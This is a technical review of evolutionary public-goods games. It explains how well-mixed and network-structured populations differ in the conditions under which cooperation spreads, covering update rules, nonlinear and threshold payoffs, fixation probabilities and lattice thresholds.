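# Well-mixed and structured populations in evolutionary public-goods games: when network structure helps cooperation and when it hinders it

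## The game, the two kinds of population and the measures of success

A public-goods game models situations where individuals can give up some of their own resources to produce something that benefits everyone in their group, including those who contribute nothing. Some yeast cells, for example, secrete the enzyme invertase, which breaks down sugar outside the cell, where cells that don't make the enzyme can also feed on it. Street lighting is similar because it also benefits residents who evade the tax that funds it. Game theorists call those who contribute cooperators and those who don't defectors.

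Evolutionary game theory studies whether cooperation or defection spreads when successful individuals leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Its simplest models assume a well-mixed population, in which every individual is equally likely to meet and to imitate every other. Real populations are rarely well mixed. Cells sit next to their own descendants, and people deal mostly with relatives, colleagues and friends. Models of structured populations therefore place individuals on a network, where they interact with and imitate only their neighbours. Structure helps cooperation in many of these models, but in others it makes no difference or hinders it. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers define helping cooperation differently.

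### The linear game

Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, give the standard version. Each of G players chooses whether to pay a cost c into a common pool. The pool then grows by a multiplication factor r, and all G players receive equal shares of it, whether they paid or not. If n players cooperate, the payoffs are:

- for a defector: rnc/G
- for a cooperator: rnc/G − c

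The game is linear because every contribution adds the same amount, rc/G, to each player's share. In nonlinear versions, each further contribution adds more than the last (synergy) or less (discounting). The payoffs below are for five players, a multiplication factor of 3 and a cost of 1.

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
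| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – |

If all five players contribute, each gains 2, and if nobody contributes, nobody gains anything. In every mixed group, defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators because they receive the same share without contributing. A cooperator also does better by switching to defection, whatever the other four do. Its contribution of 1 grows to 3, but only a fifth of that, 0.6, comes back to it, so it gains 0.4 by keeping the 1.

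This dilemma exists when r lies between 1 and G. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total payoff. Above G, each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the contributor, but defectors still earn more than cooperators in any mixed group, as Hauert (2005) points out in *Public goods games*. Suppose r = 6 in a group of five with four cooperators. The defector earns 4.8 and the cooperators 3.8 each, but the defector would earn 5 by cooperating. A player can therefore earn more than the rest of its group and still gain by switching. Whether evolution depends on the comparison between group members or between a player's two options depends on how groups form.

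### Evolution without calculation

John Maynard Smith and George Price brought game theory into biology in the 1970s by treating payoffs as reproductive success. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes two ways to read the resulting models. In the biological reading, individuals inherit their strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs produce more offspring. In the cultural reading, individuals copy others who seem to be doing well. Neither reading requires anyone to work out the sums above, so the models can apply to bacteria as well as to people who copy success without thinking about what causes it.

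### Random groups and overlapping groups

Calling a population "well-mixed" assumes that both a player's co-players and the individuals it might imitate are random samples of the population (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013, *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*). If a share x of a large population cooperates, the number of cooperators among a player's G − 1 co-players follows a binomial distribution with mean (G − 1)x.

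Cooperators and defectors have the same mean number of cooperators among their co-players, so their average payoffs differ only by the effect of a player's own contribution, rc/G − c, which is −0.4 in the example. Cooperators therefore decline from any starting share when r is below G and spread when r is above it. Defectors earn more than the cooperators in their own groups, but a cooperator's group always includes at least one cooperator, itself, so the average payoff difference across the population equals the change a player would get by switching from defection to cooperation.

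The term "well-mixed" does not specify group size. Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, note that a population can be well-mixed whether it plays only in pairs, only in threes or in equal amounts of both. A fair comparison with a network therefore has to fix the group size as well.

On a network, each player usually organises one game with all its neighbours and also joins the games its neighbours organise, an arrangement that Pires and Broom credit to Santos and colleagues. If the network is regular, meaning that every player has the same number of neighbours, k, then each player belongs to k + 1 overlapping groups, each of size G = k + 1. On a square lattice, where k = 4, each player belongs to five groups of five.

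These groups include players who are not directly linked in the network. On the square lattice, a player shares groups with twelve others: its four neighbours and eight players two steps away. It plays two games with each neighbour and each of the four diagonal players, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. Perc and colleagues stress that shared membership creates effective links between players who have no direct connection, so the game is more than a collection of two-player encounters.

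Some researchers add up a player's payoffs from its k + 1 games, and others, including Wang and Su, average them. The choice can change the result on irregular networks, but it only rescales the payoffs on a regular network, where everyone plays the same number of games.

The table shows how structure might help cooperators. A cooperator in a group with three other cooperators earns 1.4, while a defector in a group with a single cooperator earns 0.6. If cooperators tend to have more cooperators around them than defectors do (a pattern called assortment), they can earn more than defectors on average, even though they earn less than every defector in their own groups.

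In two-player games, a well-mixed population is a network in which everyone is everyone else's neighbour. *When selection pays* (2024) points out that public-goods games lack this correspondence, because players form groups differently in the two settings. If everyone is connected under the overlapping-groups arrangement, each game contains the whole population. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, instead compare random groups of size G with overlapping groups of size k + 1, setting both to five in their main comparison. This is sensible, but introducing the network then changes both who shares a group with whom and who can imitate whom.

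### Update rules and selection strength

A model also needs a rule for how strategies spread. Under pairwise comparison, a random individual A looks at one random neighbour B (in a well-mixed population, at anyone) and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−s(π_B − π_A)])

where π_A and π_B are their payoffs and s is the strength of selection. When the payoffs are equal the probability is one half. Individuals sometimes copy a neighbour who is doing worse.

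Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness, which rises with payoff. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also interpret this as social learning, in which an individual who decides to update chooses among its neighbours' strategies, favouring the successful ones. The individual's own payoff does not affect this choice, whereas under pairwise comparison it does.

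The update rule affects which players compete with each other. According to Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, pairwise comparison amounts to competition between a player and its immediate neighbours, while death-birth updating amounts to competition between players two steps apart. They are two steps apart because the players competing for an empty site are all neighbours of that site. In the linear game, this difference alone can determine whether a regular network helps cooperators.

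Under weak selection, payoffs change the chance of being copied only slightly. With s = 0.01, a payoff advantage of 1 raises the copying probability from 0.5 to 0.5025. Under strong selection, payoffs largely determine who is copied. With s = 10, the same advantage raises the probability above 0.9999, and as s grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 for any advantage.

Wang and colleagues defend weak selection by arguing that many things besides the game affect reproduction. That is plausible, but surely it matters as much that weak selection makes the mathematics manageable. They also note that no simple closed-form solution exists for structured populations in general unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

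Zhu and colleagues derive an equation for a very large well-mixed population under pairwise comparison. It shows that the selection strength s affects how fast the share of cooperators changes but never the direction of change. This need not hold on networks, where strong selection can change both the patterns that cooperators and defectors form and how quickly those patterns form.

### What it means for cooperation to do better

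Researchers who run computer simulations usually report the share of cooperators once the population has settled. This measure is intuitive, but it can hide how much the result depends on the population's starting state. Theorists also use several other measures.

In a very large population, random fluctuations average out and the share of cooperators follows a predictable path. The emergence threshold is the lowest r at which a positive share of cooperators can persist from some starting point. The stabilisation threshold is the r above which defectors disappear from every mixed starting point. Both equal G in the linear, well-mixed game, but they can differ in other settings. Hauert's companion tutorial on structured populations describes lattices on which cooperators vanish below one value of r and defectors vanish above a higher one.

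Between the thresholds, cooperators and defectors may coexist, or the outcome may depend on the starting share of cooperators. In the second case, a useful measure is the size of full cooperation's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it.

Zhu and colleagues give an example that keeps G = 5 and r = 3 but makes the benefits nonlinear. Each group has a 60% chance of synergy, in which each further contribution adds 40% more than the last, and a 40% chance of discounting, in which each adds 40% less. For a well-mixed population, their equation puts the emergence threshold at 5 and the stabilisation threshold at about 2.1. At r = 3, which lies between the two, cooperators take over if they start above about 67% of the population and die out if they start below it. Full cooperation is therefore stable, but a handful of cooperators can't establish it unless chance carries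 them past that tipping point.

Luck is what the remaining measure, the fixation probability, takes into account. In a finite population without new mutations, one strategy eventually takes over, and the fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy is the one. Traulsen and Hauert derive it for well-mixed populations from a simple ratio. Let γ_j be the probability that the number of cooperators falls from j to j − 1, divided by the probability that it rises from j to j + 1. The fixation probability of one cooperator among N individuals is then

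1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1})

If payoffs make no difference, every ratio is 1, the denominator is N and the fixation probability is 1/N. Researchers say that selection favours cooperation when a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds this neutral value.

The benchmark is low. In a population of 100 it is 1%, so a cooperator with a 1.1% chance of taking over the population passes, although it still fails about 99 times in 100. The test also covers only one starting point, a single cooperator among defectors. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extends it, for two-player games, to any arrangement of cooperators and defectors. On a network the arrangement matters as well as the number, because ten cooperators side by side can have different chances from ten scattered ones.

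Researchers use "emergence" and "stabilisation" for different measures. Zhu and colleagues use them for thresholds in r, while *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2014) uses them for tests on fixation probability. In that paper, selection favours the emergence of cooperation if a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors is above 1/N, and its stabilisation if a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators is below 1/N.

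In the tipping-point example, cooperation at r = 3 has passed the emergence threshold but not the stabilisation threshold. The fixation tests give the opposite result for the same payoffs in a large well-mixed population under weak selection. Selection opposes cooperators until they make up two-thirds of the population, and a lone cooperator's fixation probability is below 1/N, so selection does not favour the emergence of cooperation. A lone defector's fixation probability is also below 1/N, so selection does favour the stabilisation of cooperation. Pires and Broom call this combination of two low fixation probabilities bi-stability, which is probably the clearest description.

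For linear games, the two fixation tests agree. Li and colleagues show that on large regular networks, a cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N exactly when a defector's is below 1/N, and also exactly when the cooperator's is higher than the defector's. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, likewise find that comparing a cooperator's fixation probability with the neutral benchmark and comparing it with a defector's give the same condition in linear games but different conditions in nonlinear ones.

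None of these measures shows how long change takes. A threshold marks where the direction of change reverses. In Zhu and colleagues' weak-selection equation for networks, doubling s doubles the speed of change but leaves every threshold unchanged. Fixation probabilities don't determine speed either. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) compares two update processes whose fixation probabilities match under weak selection but whose average times to fixation differ.

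Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time to fixation grows exponentially with population size when the equations for large populations predict coexistence. A cooperator may then have a better-than-neutral chance of taking over, but the takeover could take too long to observe. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019), in *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time*, report that networks which raise the fixation probability of advantageous mutants typically also lengthen the time to fixation. Their result concerns mutants with an intrinsic advantage rather than players in a game, but *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (2026) describes a similar trade-off as common for cooperators on ordinary networks.

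## Theory for well-mixed populations

### The replicator equation

Suppose a share x of a large well-mixed population cooperates. Under pairwise comparison, defectors consider copying cooperators exactly as often as cooperators consider copying defectors, at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). The share of cooperators therefore rises or falls depending on which of the two is more likely to go through with it. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, subtract one flow from the other and get

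dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[s(π_C − π_D)/2]

where dx/dt is the rate of change of x, and π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always has the same sign as the quantity inside it, and the two are almost equal when that quantity is small. Under weak selection, and with time measured in suitable units, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

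This is the replicator equation. In the linear game, the payoff difference is rc/G − c, as in the previous section, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)c(r/G − 1)

The sign of the right-hand side doesn't depend on x, so cooperators win if r exceeds G and lose if r is below G, whatever their starting share.

Finite populations need a small correction because nobody can be their own co-player. If X of N individuals cooperate, a cooperator draws its co-players from N − 1 others of whom X − 1 cooperate, while a defector draws from N − 1 others of whom X cooperate. A defector therefore has slightly more cooperators around it, by (G − 1)/(N − 1) on average. Subtracting the value of those extra contributions from the cooperator's advantage gives the condition

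r > G(N − 1)/(N − G)

For groups of five, cooperators need r above 5.2 in a population of 100 and above 9 in a population of 10. If the group is the whole population, no value of r is high enough, because everyone shares the same pool and defectors always earn c more than cooperators. Hauert and McAvoy point out that this holds even when a defector would earn more by contributing. By refusing, it lowers its own payoff but lowers the others' payoffs more, which biologists call spite.

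### Synergy and discounting

Archetti and Scheuring (2011) say in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* that they know of no linear public goods in biology, only artificial ones in behavioural experiments. For instance, the first yeast cell to release invertase may save its neighbours from starvation, but more sugar is worth little to cells that have already fed. Other enzyme reactions speed up more than proportionally as the enzyme accumulates.

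Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, capture both patterns with one extra parameter, w. The first cooperator in a group produces a benefit b, the second produces bw, the third bw², and the j-th bw^(j−1). All G members share the total equally. In a group with n cooperators, the payoffs are:

- for a defector: (b/G)(1 + w + w² + … + w^(n−1))
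- for a cooperator: the same amount minus c

Benefits are synergistic if w is above 1 and discounted if it is below 1. If w = 1, the game is linear. The multiplication factor r is now b/c, the benefit-to-cost ratio of the first contribution.

A player with j cooperators among its co-players adds bw^j/G to its own payoff by cooperating. Averaging this over the binomial distribution of j gives a compact result, which Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, write as

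dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(r/G)(1 + (w − 1)x)^(G−1) − 1]

with time again rescaled. Both critical values follow from the bracket. When cooperators are very rare, x is close to 0 and the bracket is r/G − 1, so they spread if r exceeds G. When defectors are very rare, x is close to 1 and the bracket is rw^(G−1)/G − 1, so full cooperation resists them if r exceeds G/w^(G−1).

The first value does not depend on w at all. A rare cooperator in a well-mixed population almost never shares a group with another one, so it gains nothing from synergy and loses nothing from discounting. For G = 5, the values are:

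| w | Rare cooperators spread if r exceeds | Full cooperation resists defectors if r exceeds | Outcome between the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 38.6 | coexistence |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.2 | coexistence |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | – |
| 1.2 | 5 | 2.4 | all cooperate or all defect |
| 1.4 | 5 | 1.3 | all cooperate or all defect |

With discounting, G is the emergence threshold and G/w^(G−1) is the stabilisation threshold. With synergy, they swap, because full cooperation becomes stable at a lower r than rare cooperators need to spread. (Zhu and colleagues use "emergence threshold" for the value at which rare cooperators spread, which is why it was the higher number in their tipping-point example.)

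To see where coexistence comes from, take w = 0.8, r = 7 and a cost of 1. The first contributor in a group gets back 1.4 from its own contribution, the second 1.12, the third 0.90 and the fifth only 0.57. It pays to contribute when few others do and to defect when many do, so cooperators increase when rare and decline when common. The bracket in the equation is zero when

x = [(G/r)^(1/(G−1)) − 1]/(w − 1)

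which is 40% in this case. The population returns to that mix after any small disturbance. Stability doesn't make the mix efficient, though. Everyone earns an average of 2.0 there, compared with 3.7 if everyone cooperated.

With synergy, the return instead rises with each additional contributor. With w = 1.2 and r = 3, the first contributor gets back 0.6, the third 0.86, the fourth 1.04 and the fifth 1.24, so a player gains by contributing only if most of the others already do. The same formula gives a tipping point at 68% contributors. Raising r to 4 lowers the tipping point to 29%, and at r = 5 it reaches zero. Llabrés and colleagues simulated 12,000 players and found excellent agreement with the predictions for both discounting and synergy.

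With w = 1.2, increasing group size from five to ten raises the r that rare cooperators need to spread, from 5 to 10, but lowers the r needed to keep full cooperation stable, from 2.4 to 1.9. The last contributor gets a smaller share of the benefit in the larger group, but the benefit of that contribution is multiplied by w nine times instead of four, which more than makes up for the smaller share.

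These games have at most one mixed equilibrium. In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) list what a player would gain by switching to cooperation when 0, 1, 2 and so on of its co-players cooperate. They prove that the number of mixed equilibria equals the number of times this list changes sign, or is smaller by an even number. With a constant w, the gains steadily rise or fall, so they change sign at most once. They can change sign twice if a population mixes synergistic and discounting groups, or if the good has a threshold.

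### Threshold games

Some public goods appear only when enough individuals contribute. In the simplest version, every member of the group receives b if at least k of the G members cooperate, and nothing otherwise. Cooperators pay c either way. (Here b is what each player receives, not a total to be divided.)

A contribution makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 of the co-players contribute. The average advantage of cooperating is therefore b times the probability of being decisive, minus the cost:

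π_C − π_D = b·C(G−1, k−1)·x^(k−1)·(1 − x)^(G−k) − c

where C(G−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 co-players from G − 1. For groups of five that need three contributors, the probability of being decisive is 6x²(1 − x)². It peaks at 37.5% when half the population cooperates. At low x the group usually falls short anyway, and at high x it usually succeeds anyway.

If the cost is more than 37.5% of the benefit, cooperators die out from every starting point. If it is less, cooperators earn more than defectors over a middle range of x. The bottom of that range is a tipping point, and the top is a stable mix of cooperators and defectors. The next table gives both points for groups of five when the benefit is five times the cost.

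| Contributors needed (k) | Cooperators die out if they start below | Otherwise they settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 33% |
| 2 | 6% | 55% |
| 3 | 24% | 76% |
| 4 | 45% | 94% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% |

When a public good requires more contributors, cooperation ends up more common, but cooperators must make up a larger share of the population at the start. They can spread from very small numbers only when a single contributor is enough.

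The outcome can also depend on history. Suppose three contributors are needed and the cost rises temporarily from 20% to 40% of the benefit, long enough to eliminate the cooperators. When the cost falls again, cooperation doesn't recover, because a handful of new cooperators would be far below the tipping point. Archetti and Scheuring describe this effect, known as hysteresis, in a three-player game that needs two contributors.

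They also argue that threshold games are a better guide to biology than the linear game. Many biological benefits follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The curve approaches a threshold as its steep part gets steeper, and a straight line as that part gets shallower. They find that most curves in between behave like the threshold game, with a stable mix as long as the cost isn't too high. On this view, cooperation can often persist without assortment, and so without population structure.

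One objection is that the temporary groups are themselves a kind of structure. Groups with enough cooperators produce more offspring than groups without, so competition between groups might sustain cooperation. Károlyi and Scheuring, in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, answer this objection with a model in which the population never divides into competing groups. Individuals play with randomly chosen co-players, and then randomly chosen pairs compare payoffs. This leads to the same replicator equation, and simulations of 2,000 individuals settled very close to the equation's predictions.

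This answer holds only if the two individuals in each comparison played in different groups. Within a group, a defector always earns c more than a cooperator, so if individuals compared themselves only with members of their own group, defectors would win whatever the threshold. The condition is almost always met in a large well-mixed population. It usually fails on a network, because the neighbours a player might copy are also its co-players. The result is also better at explaining how cooperation persists than how it begins, because rare cooperators are at a disadvantage whenever the threshold is above one contributor.

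### A lone cooperator's chances

Under weak selection, a lone cooperator's fixation probability depends most on the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors when cooperators are few. The denominator of the formula in the previous section is 1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + …, where γ_i is the ratio of losses to gains when there are i cooperators. Each ratio is approximately 1 minus s times the cooperators' payoff advantage at that stage, and the earlier ratios appear in more terms: γ_1 is in N − 1 of them, γ_2 in N − 2 and the last in only one.

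In a large population, this amounts to averaging the payoff advantage over all values of x with a weight of 1 − x. Carrying out the average gives a weight proportional to G − j to the case where a player has j cooperating co-players. A lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if

Σ (G − j)(bw^j/G − c) > 0, summed from j = 0 to j = G − 1

In *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) derive the general version for any game with two strategies. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) also credits Kurokawa and Ihara, who published it in 2009, and Lessard, who extended it to a broader class of processes in 2011.

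For three players, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, so the condition is

3(b/3 − c) + 2(bw/3 − c) + (bw²/3 − c) > 0

Collecting the terms gives b(3 + 2w + w²)/3 > 6c, or

b/c > 18/(3 + 2w + w²)

With w = 1, this condition becomes r > 3. If each contribution is worth twice the last (w = 2), the threshold falls to 1.64, and if each is worth half the last (w = 0.5), it rises to 4.24. Synergy now helps a lone cooperator, although it made no difference to whether rare cooperators spread in an infinite population. It helps here because fixation depends on every stage up to full cooperation, including the later ones, when cooperators often meet each other.

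Comparing a lone cooperator's chance of taking over with a lone defector's requires no weights, because the comparison treats populations with few cooperators the same as populations with many. For three players, the cooperator has the better chance if b/c > 9/(1 + w + w²), which is 1.29 for w = 2. Between 1.29 and 1.64, the cooperator has the better chance, but both are less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. For w = 0.5, between 4.24 and 5.14, the defector has the better chance, and both are more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

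In two-player games with a tipping point, the fixation test reduces to the one-third rule, under which a lone cooperator beats the neutral benchmark if the tipping point is below one-third. Gokhale and Traulsen show that this rule is not exact for larger groups. It is still a good approximation in these examples. With three players and w = 2, the tipping point at b/c = 1.64 is about 35%. Hauert and McAvoy find that the rule remains exact for groups of any size if the multiplication factor changes linearly with the number of contributors.

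For five players, the condition is r > 75/(5 + 4w + 3w² + 2w³ + w⁴), which is about 3.8 for w = 1.2 and 6.5 for w = 0.8. So at r = 4 and w = 1.2, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant, even though selection works against cooperators until they reach 29% of the population.

That result requires very weak selection. Hauert and McAvoy stress that whether selection is weak depends on its strength, s, multiplied by the population size, so s = 0.01 is weak among 10 individuals but not among 10,000. As selection strengthens, cooperators become less likely to spread by chance through the range of frequencies where selection works against them. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, note that under strong selection, the stability test for finite populations becomes the same as for infinite ones. Rare cooperators in a large well-mixed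 population then need r above G again, however strong the synergy.

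## Theory for linear games on regular networks

In a large well-mixed population, cooperators win the linear game if r exceeds the group size, G. A regular network doesn't change this threshold if players update by pairwise comparison, but lowers it if they use death-birth updating. On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, death-birth updating lowers it from 5 to about 3.57. Both update rules cluster cooperators, so clustering alone can't explain the difference. The results below assume weak selection and, unless a population size is given, a very large population.

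### How copying produces assortment

A player who copies a neighbour ends up next to someone with the same strategy. This is true of any strategy, even if payoffs make no difference.

Pair approximation quantifies the effect by tracking the share of cooperators and how often cooperators and defectors are neighbours. It ignores larger patterns by assuming that the chance of a player's neighbour cooperating depends only on that player's own strategy. Let q_C be this chance for a cooperator's neighbour and q_D the chance for a defector's neighbour.

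Li and colleagues find the difference between the two by counting links between cooperators. Suppose a defector copies a cooperating neighbour. That neighbour certainly cooperates, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_D, so the switch creates 1 + (k − 1)q_D links between cooperators on average. Now suppose a cooperator copies a defecting neighbour. Only the other k − 1 neighbours can be cooperators, each with probability q_C, so the switch destroys (k − 1)q_C links. Under weak selection, switches to cooperation and switches to defection are almost equally common, and the number of links settles when

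1 + (k − 1)q_D = (k − 1)q_C

which gives

q_C − q_D = 1/(k − 1)

If 10% of the population cooperates and each player has four neighbours, on average 40% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 7% of a defector's. The gap is one-third with four neighbours but one-seventh with eight, because the neighbour a player copied makes up a smaller part of its neighbourhood. Defectors cluster as strongly as cooperators do.

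When s is small, the gap settles faster than the share of cooperators changes. Copying rearranges neighbourhoods at a rate that hardly depends on payoffs, whereas selection changes the share of cooperators at a rate proportional to s. We can therefore calculate payoffs as if the gap were always 1/(k − 1).

### Pairwise comparison

Suppose a cooperator A and a defector B are neighbours on a network without triangles, meaning that no two of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other. A and B each belong to k + 1 groups, and they share two of these, the one A organises and the one B organises. Every member of a group receives the same share, so the benefits from these two groups cancel when A and B compare payoffs.

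That leaves the k − 1 groups organised by A's other neighbours and the k − 1 groups organised by B's other neighbours. On average, one of A's groups has more cooperators than one of B's because of:

- A itself, who adds 1
- the organiser, who is a cooperator's neighbour and not a defector's, which adds 1/(k − 1)
- the organiser's other k − 1 neighbours, who add another 1/(k − 1) between them

The last figure comes from applying the gap twice. The organiser, as A's neighbour, is more likely to cooperate by 1/(k − 1), and a cooperating organiser makes each of its own neighbours more likely to cooperate by 1/(k − 1). The effect on each of the organiser's k − 1 other neighbours is therefore 1/(k − 1)², which adds up to 1/(k − 1).

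Each of A's groups therefore has 1 + 2/(k − 1) more cooperators, which equals (k + 1)/(k − 1). Over k − 1 groups, this comes to k + 1 extra contributions. Each is worth rc/(k + 1) to A, so A receives rc more than B in total. But A also pays c in each of its k + 1 groups. It earns more than B if

rc > (k + 1)c, or r > k + 1

Since G = k + 1, this equals the well-mixed threshold. On a square lattice, A benefits from five more contributions than B and contributes five times.

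In a well-mixed population, a cooperator who plays k + 1 games also benefits from k + 1 more contributions than a defector does, all of them its own. On the network, A's contributions to the two groups it shares with B give it no advantage over B, because B receives the same share of them. A therefore loses two of its extra contributions. Assortment adds 2/(k − 1) contributions in each of the k − 1 other groups, or two in total, so the loss and the gain cancel for any number of neighbours.

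The share of cooperators doesn't appear in this condition, so the emergence and stabilisation thresholds coincide, as they do in the well-mixed game. The network slows evolution because a clustered population has fewer links between cooperators and defectors. With four neighbours, comparisons between a cooperator and a defector are two-thirds as frequent as in a well-mixed population with the same share of cooperators, so the pair approximation gives the same replicator equation with its right-hand side multiplied by two-thirds. Zhu and colleagues, who also use pair approximation with pairwise comparison, likewise find that the linear game switches from full defection to full cooperation at r = k + 1.

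The agreement with the well-mixed result also holds without the approximation. *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) derives an exact condition for finite networks on which every position looks the same, such as a lattice that wraps around at its edges. The condition is identical to the one for a well-mixed population of the same size. For groups of five, the threshold is 6 with 25 players and about 5.05 with 400, and the paper's lattice simulations agree with both values.

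### Death-birth updating

Suppose a player Z dies and two of its neighbours, A and B, compete to fill its place. On a network without triangles, A and B are not neighbours. In the pair approximation, which ignores loops, the only group they share is the one Z organised.

A can therefore benefit from the group it organises without B receiving the same share. On average, this group has two more cooperators than the group B organises. One is A. A's k − 1 neighbours other than Z together account for the second, because each one's probability of cooperating is higher by 1/(k − 1). Z belongs to both groups, so it doesn't affect the difference. The groups organised by A's other neighbours provide k + 1 extra contributions, as before.

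A now benefits from k + 3 more contributions than B, while still paying k + 1 times. It earns more if

r(k + 3)/(k + 1) > k + 1, or r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3)

With k = 4, A has seven extra contributions to set against five payments, and the threshold is 25/7, or about 3.57.

Li and colleagues tested this rule on random regular networks of 400 players, estimating each fixation probability from a million runs. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over rose above 1/400, the neutral value, near the predicted threshold.

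In terms of group size, the threshold is G²/(G + 2), which is lower than G by 2G/(G + 2). This reduction is about 1.4 for groups of five and stays below 2 for any group size. In triangle-free networks, structure therefore helps substantially in small groups but only slightly in large ones.

### When neighbours are also competitors

The effect of the update rule is easier to see in a two-player game such as the donation game, in which a cooperator loses c for each neighbour and each neighbour gains b. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues found in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (2006) that death-birth updating favours cooperation on a large regular network if b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours each individual has.

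The same kind of counting gives their rule. A cooperator and a defector who compete for Z's place both receive b from Z if Z cooperated and nothing otherwise. Among their other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector does, because (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1. The cooperator therefore receives b more than the defector but loses kc by cooperating, so it has a higher payoff only if b > kc.

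Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator still receives b more from its other neighbours, but it also gives b to the defector it competes with and gets nothing back. The two amounts cancel, leaving the cooperator worse off by kc however large b is. In the public-goods game, a high enough r can still favour cooperators under pairwise comparison, because a contributor gets back part of its own contribution.

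Biologists knew about this kind of cancellation long before the network rules. If offspring stay near their parents, animals that help their neighbours mostly help relatives, which should favour altruism, but those relatives also compete with one another for nearby places. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, used a model of a population divided into patches to show that the two effects can cancel exactly, so limited dispersal does not affect whether altruism evolves. Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin (1992), in *Can altruism evolve in purely viscous populations?*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Their altruists formed patches, but the patches could not export their extra offspring to other areas, and selfish neighbours easily invaded them.

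Death-birth updating partly avoids this problem by separating a cooperator's competitors from the players who benefit most from its contributions. The separation is incomplete in the public-goods game because two competitors still share Z's group.

Real individuals may do something in between. Wang and Szolnoki study a rule under which a player chooses among its own strategy and its neighbours' strategies, favouring the successful ones, and can give its own strategy extra weight. They call the extra weight inertia. The resulting condition compares a cooperator's payoff with a weighted average of the payoffs one step and two steps away. Giving a player's own strategy more weight shifts the average towards immediate neighbours. For a large square lattice with four neighbours each, their formula gives:

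| Weight of a player's own strategy | Threshold for r |
|---|---|
| none (death-birth updating) | 3.57 |
| the same as one neighbour's | 3.95 |
| the same as all four neighbours' together | 4.41 |
| approaching infinity | 5 |

So the benefit of structure doesn't depend on players ignoring their own success completely. It shrinks gradually as their own strategies count for more.

Wang and Szolnoki offer a different explanation for why inertia hinders cooperation. In their simulations, players with high inertia form large patches more slowly, which leaves more boundaries where defectors can exploit cooperators. This explanation can't be complete, because when they add inertia to pairwise comparison, players also switch less often but the threshold doesn't move. The change in who competes with whom accounts for both results.

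### What triangles change

Many networks have triangles. If each player on a square lattice also interacts with its diagonal neighbours, then k = 8, G = 9, and many of a player's neighbours are neighbours of one another. For death-birth updating, pair approximation gives a threshold of 81/11, or about 7.36, while the exact value is 81/14, or about 5.79. Both are below 9, but the approximation gives only about half of the actual reduction.

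Su and colleagues published the exact theory for regular networks in 2019, and Wang and Su recover it as a special case of their own. For a large population under death-birth updating, the condition is

r > G²/[G + 2 + (G − 2)𝒞]

where 𝒞 is the clustering coefficient, the proportion of pairs of a player's neighbours who are neighbours of each other. If 𝒞 is zero, this is the pair-approximation result.

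The term (G − 2)𝒞 is the average number of neighbours that two linked players have in common. On the lattice with diagonals, players side by side have four common neighbours and players on a diagonal have two, so the average is three. On average, a cooperator then benefits from 14 more contributions than the defector it competes with, whereas pair approximation predicts 11.

The next table compares the two methods on square lattices with increasingly large neighbourhoods, using exact values from Wang and Szolnoki.

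| Group size (G) | Average common neighbours | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth, pair approximation | Death-birth, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 7.36 | 5.79 |
| 13 | 5 | 13 | 11.27 | 8.45 |
| 25 | 12 | 25 | 23.15 | 16.03 |

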